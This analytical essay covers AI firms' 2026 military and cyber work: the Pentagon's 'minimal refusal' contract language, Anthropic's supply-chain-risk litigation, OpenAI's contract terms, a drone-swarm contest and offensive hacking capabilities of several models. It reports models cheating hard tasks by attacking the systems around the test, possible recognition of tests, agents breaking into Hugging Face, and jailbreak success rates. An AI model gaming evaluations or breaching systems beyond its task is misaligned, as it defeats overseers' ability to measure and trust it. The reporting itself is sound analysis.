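Ordinary chatbots refuse many requests that an air force would consider routine. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declines to help rank targets for drone strikes. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the Pentagon wanted a model that would refuse less often. The records included an updated OpenAI contract, labelled P00003, that listed testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among the company's deliverables and defined them as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003.

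OpenAI denies that it ever accepted the phrase. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the department proposed it in an earlier draft and removed it when OpenAI objected. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days afterwards, the lawyer said that it was not the final version and promised the right one, without giving a date. The department then said that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI, which does not rule out that an earlier contract contained it.

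The signatures don't settle the matter, because the phrase could have been removed from P00003 before the two sides signed it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nobody had marked this one as a draft. Evans's own account does show that the department asked for such a model.

It is less clear what the department meant by "minimal refusal." Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks it probably means a model with few safeguards or none. But the department may only have wanted a model that doesn't refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*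 (2026). Prompts from a scientist studying outbreaks can resemble those from someone planning one, so a military laboratory would have the same problem.

P00003 doesn't list the requests that the model should stop refusing, so either reading could be right. The contract OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text in it.

### The classified networks

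On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to run AI on its classified networks. Warren lists the eight companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Fewer than eight of them are rival frontier developers, since several are included mainly for chips or cloud computing, and Reflection had not yet released a model to the public.

The department's stated purpose was to combine data, improve "situational understanding" and help troops make decisions. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, more bluntly described an "unfair advantage" and "absolute decision superiority". Warren asked whether all eight companies had signed the same terms, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. Without the answers, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that wanted stricter limits was able to get them.

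### The drone-swarm contest

In January 2026 the department opened a $100 million prize contest for software that would let a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. A person can already fly several drones at once, but the hard part is getting many of them, in the air and at sea, to pursue a target together without someone steering each one.

The contest has five phases, starting with software and ending with live tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a Bloomberg story, gives the later goals as "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". When the department announced the contest, a defence official said the drones would be used offensively and that the link between people and machines would affect the drones' "lethality".

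| Company | What it offered | Result | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and xAI | Not public | Selected | Bloomberg's reporting, with no named source |
| OpenAI | To turn voice commands into digital instructions, as a partner in two other firms' bids | Both bids selected | One submission, which Bloomberg read, and a comment from OpenAI |
| Anthropic | To turn a commander's intent into instructions and coordinate the drones | Not selected | Unnamed people; most details come from one of them |
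| Google | Not public | Selected, then withdrew | Unnamed people, and records that mention an ethics review |

OpenAI's part in the bid led by Applied Intuition, which makes self-driving vehicles, was called "mission control" and involved translating commanders' instructions into orders that other software understands. If a commander says, "Search the harbour and keep two drones over the bridge," a language model can turn that into orders such as which drones go where and when they report back. Separate programs fly the drones and recognise what their cameras see. A spokesperson said that any support from OpenAI would stay within its usage policies.

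Anthropic made a very similar offer while telling the department that it would not allow Claude to be used for autonomous warfare. One person familiar with the bid told Bloomberg that Anthropic saw no conflict, because Claude would not choose targets and a human could monitor the swarm and stop it. The same person said Anthropic had also proposed joint research on how to develop and evaluate autonomous weapons safely. If that is accurate, Anthropic objects to using such weapons before they are reliable rather than to the weapons in principle.

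Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The decision followed an internal ethics review, which was a likely reason but may not have been the only one. Google had already won a place in the contest, so it gave up work that its rivals kept. It continued to work with the military, and less than three months later it was among the eight companies on the classified networks.

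### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (last revised in January 2023), classifies a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself, even when an operator can override it. An operator's ability to stop the drone swarm would therefore not have kept Anthropic within its own limits. The claim that Claude would have had no part in targeting is more relevant, but another company's software could still have supplied the targeting and turned the finished swarm into the kind of weapon that Anthropic says it won't support.

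The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. It requires designers to leave the people who command or operate a weapon "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, in the words Warren quotes. This is looser than requiring a person to approve every attack. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon and what kinds of target it may attack, then let it choose the individual targets.

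The department must also test such weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most new kinds before development and again before troops use them. But the directive is the department's own policy, which it can rewrite. In July Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to rewrite it, and how the department decides what level of judgement is "appropriate".

### Anthropic's two red lines

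Anthropic was already a willing military supplier when the dispute began. The department had been using Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security work, since March 2025, and Anthropic had been cleared to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026 its terms for the department permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

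In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. For three months Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft wording. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. He also argued that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing law. Several times he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

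Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop its restrictions. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged equipment out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the department to keep using and the second that the department could not do without it.

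Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The government's best argument is about who decides in wartime. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December meeting that it would need to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, apparently the capture of Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but an officer could reasonably worry about a supplier that asks such questions. The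 America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company may decline military work but can't embed itself in military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

That is a good reason for an army to choose another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do so. The lawsuits were about whether the government could also label the company a security risk.

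### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The 2010 law before her deals with the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had largely abandoned its claim that the company could tamper with Claude through a back door, and Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once the department has it. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

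On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility that a constrained model could shut down during an operation.

The judges applied a different law, passed in 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that manipulation does not require a bad motive and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges in the majority accepted that Anthropic has no remote switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in training and that the department will always need newer versions.

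Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate", listed alongside sabotage, meant something deliberate and deceptive, and that Congress had not written the law to punish a supplier for openly enforcing its terms. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings can both stand on the meaning of "supply chain risk", because each court applied a different definition. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's reading of the older law. Their findings on motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The appeals court found no causal link and said that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. The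 majority seems to have reached this conclusion too quickly. The refusal was clearly one cause, but a department that only wanted different terms could have stopped buying Claude without forbidding its contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated business.

For now, Lin's injunction remains in force, but the department may still use the 2018 law to remove Claude from its own contracts, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Contractors have to remove Claude only when the department tells them to in writing.

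On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's argument that the majority had read a law about hostile foreigners so broadly that it "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance.

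Such requests usually fail, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers this one more promising than most because one judge dissented and a California court had reached the opposite result (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. News coverage up to 3 December mentions no decision.

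A victory would not necessarily restore Anthropic's work with the department. In October, Emil Michael told The Information, a technology news site, that the company's return was not an option (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

### OpenAI's red lines and what it signed

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

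The contract language that OpenAI published alongside this is weaker. It lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", essentially the term that Anthropic rejected. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No US law bans such weapons, and Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate judgement rather than human control. Read literally, the clause forbids only what the department's rules already forbid, and those rules place few limits on autonomous weapons.

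OpenAI says the department can't get round the clause by loosening its rules later, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published wording only partly supports this, because the sentence about testing cites the directive by its date, but the sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date.

OpenAI got firmer terms on surveillance. On 2 March it published additional wording that bars the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government buys from companies. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The change took three days, which suggests the first version had left a gap.

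Besides the contract, OpenAI relies on controlling how the models are used. It runs them on cloud servers and does not install them on "edge" devices, such as a computer inside a drone. It also operates its own filters and has staff with security clearances working with the department. If the department broke the terms, OpenAI could end the agreement. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, so a cloud-only deal rules such weapons out. That holds for a drone that must keep working after the enemy jams its radio, but it is less convincing for a swarm that takes its orders from a command post, where a model in the cloud could do the sort of translation work that OpenAI offered in the drone contest.

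Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare had no exception for lawful uses, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limit was purely contractual. Claude Gov records risk scores for the prompts it receives, but Anthropic can't read the scores, see the prompts or block a request, so it might have learned of a violation by the department only from press reports. OpenAI could in theory see a violation and stop it, but fewer uses count as violations under its contract. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's technical safeguards "safety theater". Outsiders can't judge whether he was right because the oversight section is blacked out.

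The September ruling could also make OpenAI's position harder. The appeals court called Anthropic a risk because it could influence how future versions of Claude behave. OpenAI says it can run and update filters on the system the department is already using, which is more direct control than Anthropic ever had. By the majority's reasoning, a company that used such a filter to block a lawful order would seem to fit the definition of a risk at least as well as Anthropic did.

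By July OpenAI was asking Congress for help. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) repeats OpenAI's three restrictions without the contract's qualifying words and states the company's support for legislation on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A statute requiring human control would give the corresponding clause in OpenAI's contract much more force.

### Competition for contracts, and how far it concerns mass harm

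The companies are competing for military work. Four of them took the same award in 2025 and bid for a part in the same drone contest, and OpenAI signed a classified deal on the day Anthropic lost its place. But Anthropic's refusal shows that not all of them have lowered their limits to win, and Google's withdrawal suggests the same. OpenAI accepted a term that Anthropic would not, but it also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk and asked it to offer every laboratory the same terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

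Much of the pressure on companies to loosen their limits comes from the buyer. Hegseth cited the other suppliers as a reason for Anthropic to give way, claiming that none of them had raised such concerns, but OpenAI's published red lines make that claim a little doubtful. If the September ruling stands, the department will be able to threaten companies as well as offer them an incentive. A company might then drop a safeguard because it fears the government, whatever its rivals do, which would still be worrying but would not be a race between companies.

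Very little of the publicly known work concerns mass harm. Intelligence analysis, logistics and help with commanders' decisions can all contribute to killing, but not by themselves on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. Surveillance, the subject of one of Anthropic's two red lines, endangers liberty but is not a form of mass harm.

The drone contest comes closest, if one accepts Kallenborn's argument that a very large armed swarm choosing its own targets without human control should count as a weapon of mass destruction. The public accounts of the contest don't give a size for the swarm. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have offered software that picks targets, and what SpaceX and xAI proposed is not public. The later phases, particularly "launch to termination", are worth watching closely, but this evidence doesn't show that anyone has agreed to build such a swarm.

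The phrase "all lawful purposes" also covers some weapons of mass destruction and not others. The United States has joined treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, so the clause should not allow the department to use a model to make them. But the country lawfully keeps thousands of nuclear weapons, and planning their use is lawful too. OpenAI's contract would bar the department from using a model to make decisions that the department's rules reserve for a person, which ought to include a launch, but it would not obviously bar using a model to help choose the targets.

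## Whether the ability to attack computers was trained on purpose

Anthropic's terms let the Department of Defense use Claude for offensive cyber operations even while the company banned autonomous warfare. The companies' claim that dangerous abilities are a by-product is easiest to check for hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic said it had not set out to make a model good at breaking into computers. In August OpenAI said it had trained a model for that kind of work, to help people who defend networks.

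### Flaws, exploits and repairs

Nearly every large program contains mistakes that its makers haven't noticed. Some are harmless, but others let an outsider crash the program, read private data or take over the computer. These unnoticed security flaws are called zero-days because the program's makers have had no days to fix them. An exploit is code or data that uses a flaw to do something the makers never meant to allow.

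People who repair software often write exploits too, because a working exploit shows the program's makers that the flaw is real and how serious it is. They differ from attackers mainly in what they do with the exploit. A repair can also help attackers for a while, because the corrected version reveals where the flaw was and many organisations are slow to install it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against treating finding flaws and writing exploits as one skill. Attackers need both, but defenders can do much of their work just by finding flaws, so a sudden improvement in writing exploits is more worrying than one in finding flaws.

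### What Anthropic said about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote for the company: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed its hacking skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and said the same improvements had made it better at fixing vulnerabilities.

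Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total.

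Those are a company's tests of its own product, but the AI Security Institute, a British government body, has run others. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

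A real network would be harder to attack than the simulation, which had no defenders watching it and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

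Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests, most of them on writing exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with an error range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. Companies reported many more serious flaws after April, but they were also spending far more to look for them.

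The skill is real, but it is harder to establish whether Anthropic is right about where it came from. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's own claim is narrower, because it includes the word "explicitly". Developers can easily reward a model for work that a computer can check. Finding memory flaws is work of this kind, as Carlini and colleagues note that standard tools separate real flaws from imagined ones almost perfectly. A developer that rewards a model for debugging difficult programs may also teach it much of what a hacker needs to know, without explicitly training it to hack.

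Outsiders can't check whether the ability was trained on purpose, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the training data only as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and material that other models generated. But Anthropic had little reason to lie about it. It was about to offer the model to security teams, who were unlikely to object to security training, and OpenAI soon advertised a model with such training.

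### What OpenAI's special training added

OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at attacking computers. It announced the model on 10 August, three days after it warned that Astra might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the company started from its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and trained it to get better at finding zero-days and combining flaws into exploits. The company also trained it to refuse fewer risky requests.

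The training changed how often the model complied with hacking requests much more than it changed the model's abilities. OpenAI wrote a set of requests for advanced hacking help and measured how many each model carried out. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%. Sol completed 1.5%, or 2% for approved defenders.

The results on skill were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on the ExploitGym test, and at judging how serious new flaws were. On ExploitBench, which leaves more of the target's defences on, Sol did best within the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. Sol also did better on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports.

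This gives the by-product account some unexpected support. If a general model can match a specialist at several hacking tasks, most of the skill was there before the specialized training began. This doesn't follow if OpenAI had already trained Sol on hacking tasks, which is quite possible.

It is also weaker for the next generation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that OpenAI announced another security model on 5 November. OpenAI says the model outperforms Astra on most hacking tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. Its officials said the model had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. They said the owners had repaired all of them. If OpenAI's tests are right, special training now makes a model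 more able to hack, as well as more willing.

### The tests behind Astra's Critical rating

GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI, is a general model. When OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, it explained how it had measured the model's hacking skill but did not say whether it had deliberately trained that skill.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because some of the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol while generating far less text. It also found and used two zero-days that weren't part of the test.

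Experts then tried it on a browser and an operating system with strong defences. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer itself as soon as someone opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control.

These results are impressive, but the published examples cover only browser software and one operating system. The Critical level requires either exploits for many well-defended systems or a new kind of attack. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, and it makes sense to act on a safety threshold before the proof is complete. Readers should still be careful not to present the rating as independently confirmed.

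Astra is the most important of the three models for testing the by-product account, but it provides the least evidence. If its skill came from general training, OpenAI reached its own highest danger level without aiming for it, but if OpenAI rewarded the model for writing exploits, the company deliberately built an ability that its policy treats as critically dangerous. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how much of Astra's training involved security tasks.

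For now, the claim that the ability to attack computers wasn't trained on purpose holds for Mythos Preview, if one believes Anthropic, but not for the specialist models OpenAI sells. Training that ability on purpose doesn't show that OpenAI aims to build weapons, just as teaching locksmiths to open locks doesn't show that a school aims to help burglars. The next thing that matters is who gets access to the models.

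### Who gets access

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and offered it through Project Glasswing, whose members include Amazon Web Services, Apple, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with more than 40 other organisations. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic provided $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain free software. Anthropic later added around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

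OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers.

| Level of access | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Selected organisations that maintain important software | Mythos Preview, for defensive security work only |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Approved people and organisations | General models with fewer blocks on security work |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved teams that research flaws or test defences by attacking them | Models that OpenAI trained for hacking, which refuse much less |
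| OpenAI's ordinary service | Anyone | General models that should refuse advanced hacking requests |

OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and makes them attest that their work is authorised. Since September it has required individual members to log in with a physical security key. It gave a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking capabilities first, with Daybreak Blue to follow. It released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers.

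Anthropic withheld a whole model, while OpenAI sells its general model widely and relies on safeguards to keep the most dangerous skills from most users. OpenAI's method depends on how well the model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, up from 59% for Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, but OpenAI has separate filters behind them.

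Safeguards also have to cover the model's own behaviour, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But Astra may have recognised the tests, which makes its perfect score less reassuring.

As Anthropic says in a footnote, its safety policy did not require it to hold Mythos Preview back. The catastrophic risks it assessed under the policy were chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. The restraint was voluntary, which speaks well of the decision, but Anthropic could have decided otherwise without breaking its own rules.

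### Military and intelligence customers

OpenAI has a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the part of the American armed forces that carries out cyber-attacks. In his newsletter article *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*, Poulson calls it the company's largest public payout from the federal government. It exceeded the $2 million the Defense Department had committed under the 2025 award with the $200 million ceiling. Paul Nakasone, who used to run both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), sits on OpenAI's board.

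The contract proves that OpenAI sells to a military hacking force, but it gives little detail about what OpenAI sells. Procurement records describe the work as "AI platform training", which could mean teaching staff to use ChatGPT or something closer to operations. Poulson points out that Cyber Command attacked Iran's communications at the start of the war in February, but he doesn't show that it used OpenAI's models to do so.

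The evidence on Anthropic is more specific but comes from unnamed sources. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* summarises a Financial Times report that the NSA is using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations" and that Anthropic has placed about six engineers inside the agency to adapt the model. A person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic didn't comment.

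The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* names China and Iran as targets in its full headline, but the article says only that the NSA could use Mythos there, and that it isn't clear whether Anthropic's engineers take part in live operations. It also reports that the ban on Anthropic's products exempted the NSA's supply.

If the report is right, it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in April that its partners would have Mythos "for defensive cybersecurity purposes only". Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* draws the same contrast. Anthropic wouldn't necessarily have broken its own military terms, which allowed such work, but its April announcement gave readers no reason to expect that any user would carry out attacks.

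Some government work is defensive. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November, says that the company gives NATO's communications agency access to advanced security models to protect the alliance's networks. This is more than a trial, since NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a month.

### Whether repair can stay ahead

The argument for releasing these models to defenders first is that, if similar models are coming anyway, people who maintain software should get to search it for flaws before attackers do. Carlini and colleagues compare this with fuzzers, programs that feed other programs huge amounts of random data and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but defenders now rely on them to test important free software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour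 defenders eventually too, but warn that attackers might have the advantage in the short term.

The head start is short. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in May 2026, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, that models as capable as Mythos would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. The six-month mark passed in late November. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, IAPS, an AI policy think tank, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. It argues that the main danger is that defenders can't keep pace, because attackers have stronger incentives and face fewer barriers to automating their work.

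Software flaws take longer to repair than to find. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. That figure exaggerates the problem because the search had begun only weeks earlier, but the cause of the delay won't disappear. Anthropic was paying professionals to check each report before sending it, to avoid overwhelming maintainers, many of whom look after free software in small teams. The maintainers then have to write the repair and persuade everyone to install it. TechSpot reports that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early summer, but that figure doesn't show how many had been fixed.

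Large technology companies can probably keep up. A small hospital that can't switch off its equipment to update it is much worse off, and gains little from Apple's membership of Glasswing unless the repairs reach its own machines. Those who favor the defensive reading are right that the search has to happen, but too optimistic about how evenly the benefits will spread.

It also doesn't explain the reported work at the NSA. An agency that wants to use a zero-day to get into a foreign network has to keep the flaw secret rather than get it fixed, which leaves everyone else who uses the software exposed. The US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to report and which to keep, but the public rarely learns what it decides. A company that supplies both the people who fix flaws and the people who exploit them can honestly call its model a tool for defence, as long as it doesn't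 claim that defence is the model's only use.

### Whether the companies were answering each other

The sequence of launches in 2026 looks like two companies responding to each other. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and a somewhat better successor, Mythos 5, in June. OpenAI followed with GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, Astra in September and GPT-6 Cyber in November.

The earliest events don't fit that picture very well. OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity in February, two months before Mythos Preview. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, a source told Axios that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small set of companies through an existing access programme (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI can't have begun that work in response to the announcement, though it may have known what Anthropic was planning. Two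 companies that train models to write code would reach this point at about the same time even if neither was watching the other.

The August launch is better evidence of hurry. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber less than a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It was still working on better monitoring, planned for the following weeks, and it put off publishing the model's full safety report. OpenAI said it was moving fast because defenders have a "narrowing window" before attackers use AI on a large scale. That reason is about attackers rather than Anthropic, but a company that wanted to catch up with Glasswing would have given the same one.

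OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, even though Anthropic's security customers already had Mythos. The companies are certainly competing for these customers, but there is little evidence that either took a risk because of the other. The stronger pressure in this field may come from the customers themselves. Security researchers had complained to OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber refused too many requests, and the next version refused much less.

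### From a break-in to many deaths

Most hacking steals money or information. It could most realistically cause mass harm by cutting off electricity. An attacker would have to get into the systems that run a power grid, disable equipment in many places during extreme cold or heat, and keep the power off for weeks. People would die because heating, medical equipment and water pumps stopped.

Models are getting closer to being able to attack industrial control systems. The AI Security Institute has a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", involving such systems. Mythos Preview failed it in April, and the institute noted that the model got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never properly reached the industrial part. A month later the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, Shah reports. OpenAI has since announced a partnership with Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems,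 so it evidently takes the danger seriously.

The other parts are much harder. Power companies use different equipment and often separate it from their office networks. Real networks also have defenders, who may have the same models as the attacker. Staff can operate many switches by hand. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, workers restored it within hours. An attacker would need to do lasting physical damage at many sites at once and keep doing it while engineers made repairs.

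Even a very bad blackout might kill far fewer people than a weapon of mass destruction could. In February 2021 a winter storm left more than four million homes and businesses in Texas without power, many for days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, and some estimates are several hundred higher. For an attack to kill tens of thousands, the blackout would have to last much longer or cover a much larger area, and probably both.

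A hostile state at war might try to keep a whole region's power off, because it would have the staff, the patience and perhaps missiles to hit the same power stations. A model like Astra could save such a state months of expert work. A model could also let a criminal gang or a lone extremist attack with much less hacking expertise, but they would still have to keep the power off while thousands of people tried to restore it.

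## Chemical and biological weapons: documented research and feared use

AI-assisted mass harm is easiest to imagine in biology because a contagious virus can keep spreading long after the attack, unlike a blackout, which engineers can end. Most of the world's governments also accept a legal test for what counts as making a biological or chemical weapon, but there is no such widely accepted test for hacking or autonomous weapons.

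The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans any biological agent or toxin whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It does not list specific agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and enforced by the OPCW, similarly counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and amount fit that purpose.

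UNDRR's *Chemical Warfare Agents*, a United Nations reference page, calls this rule the general purpose criterion. Under it, a waterworks can keep tonnes of chlorine to purify drinking water, but an army that puts a much smaller amount into shells has a chemical weapon. Permitted purposes include medicine, industry, research and protection against chemical attack. Each country may have one small plant that makes the most dangerous chemicals for such purposes.

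### A model, a dataset and a test

Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the Chemical Weapons Convention mentions AI. A model is not a germ, a toxin or a chemical, so a company doesn't possess a banned weapon just because its model contains detailed information about viruses. But both treaties ban developing weapons as well as keeping them, and they forbid governments to help anyone else acquire them. A government that trained a model to design a pathogen for its army would probably be in breach even if it had not yet grown the pathogen. If a company trained the same model to design vaccines, the purpose would be lawful. The treaties bind governments, which must then pass laws that bind companies.

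The same reasoning applies to datasets. Records of how influenza mutates to escape immunity help scientists choose next year's vaccine, but they could also help someone design a more dangerous strain, so the records alone don't show which purpose their owner has.

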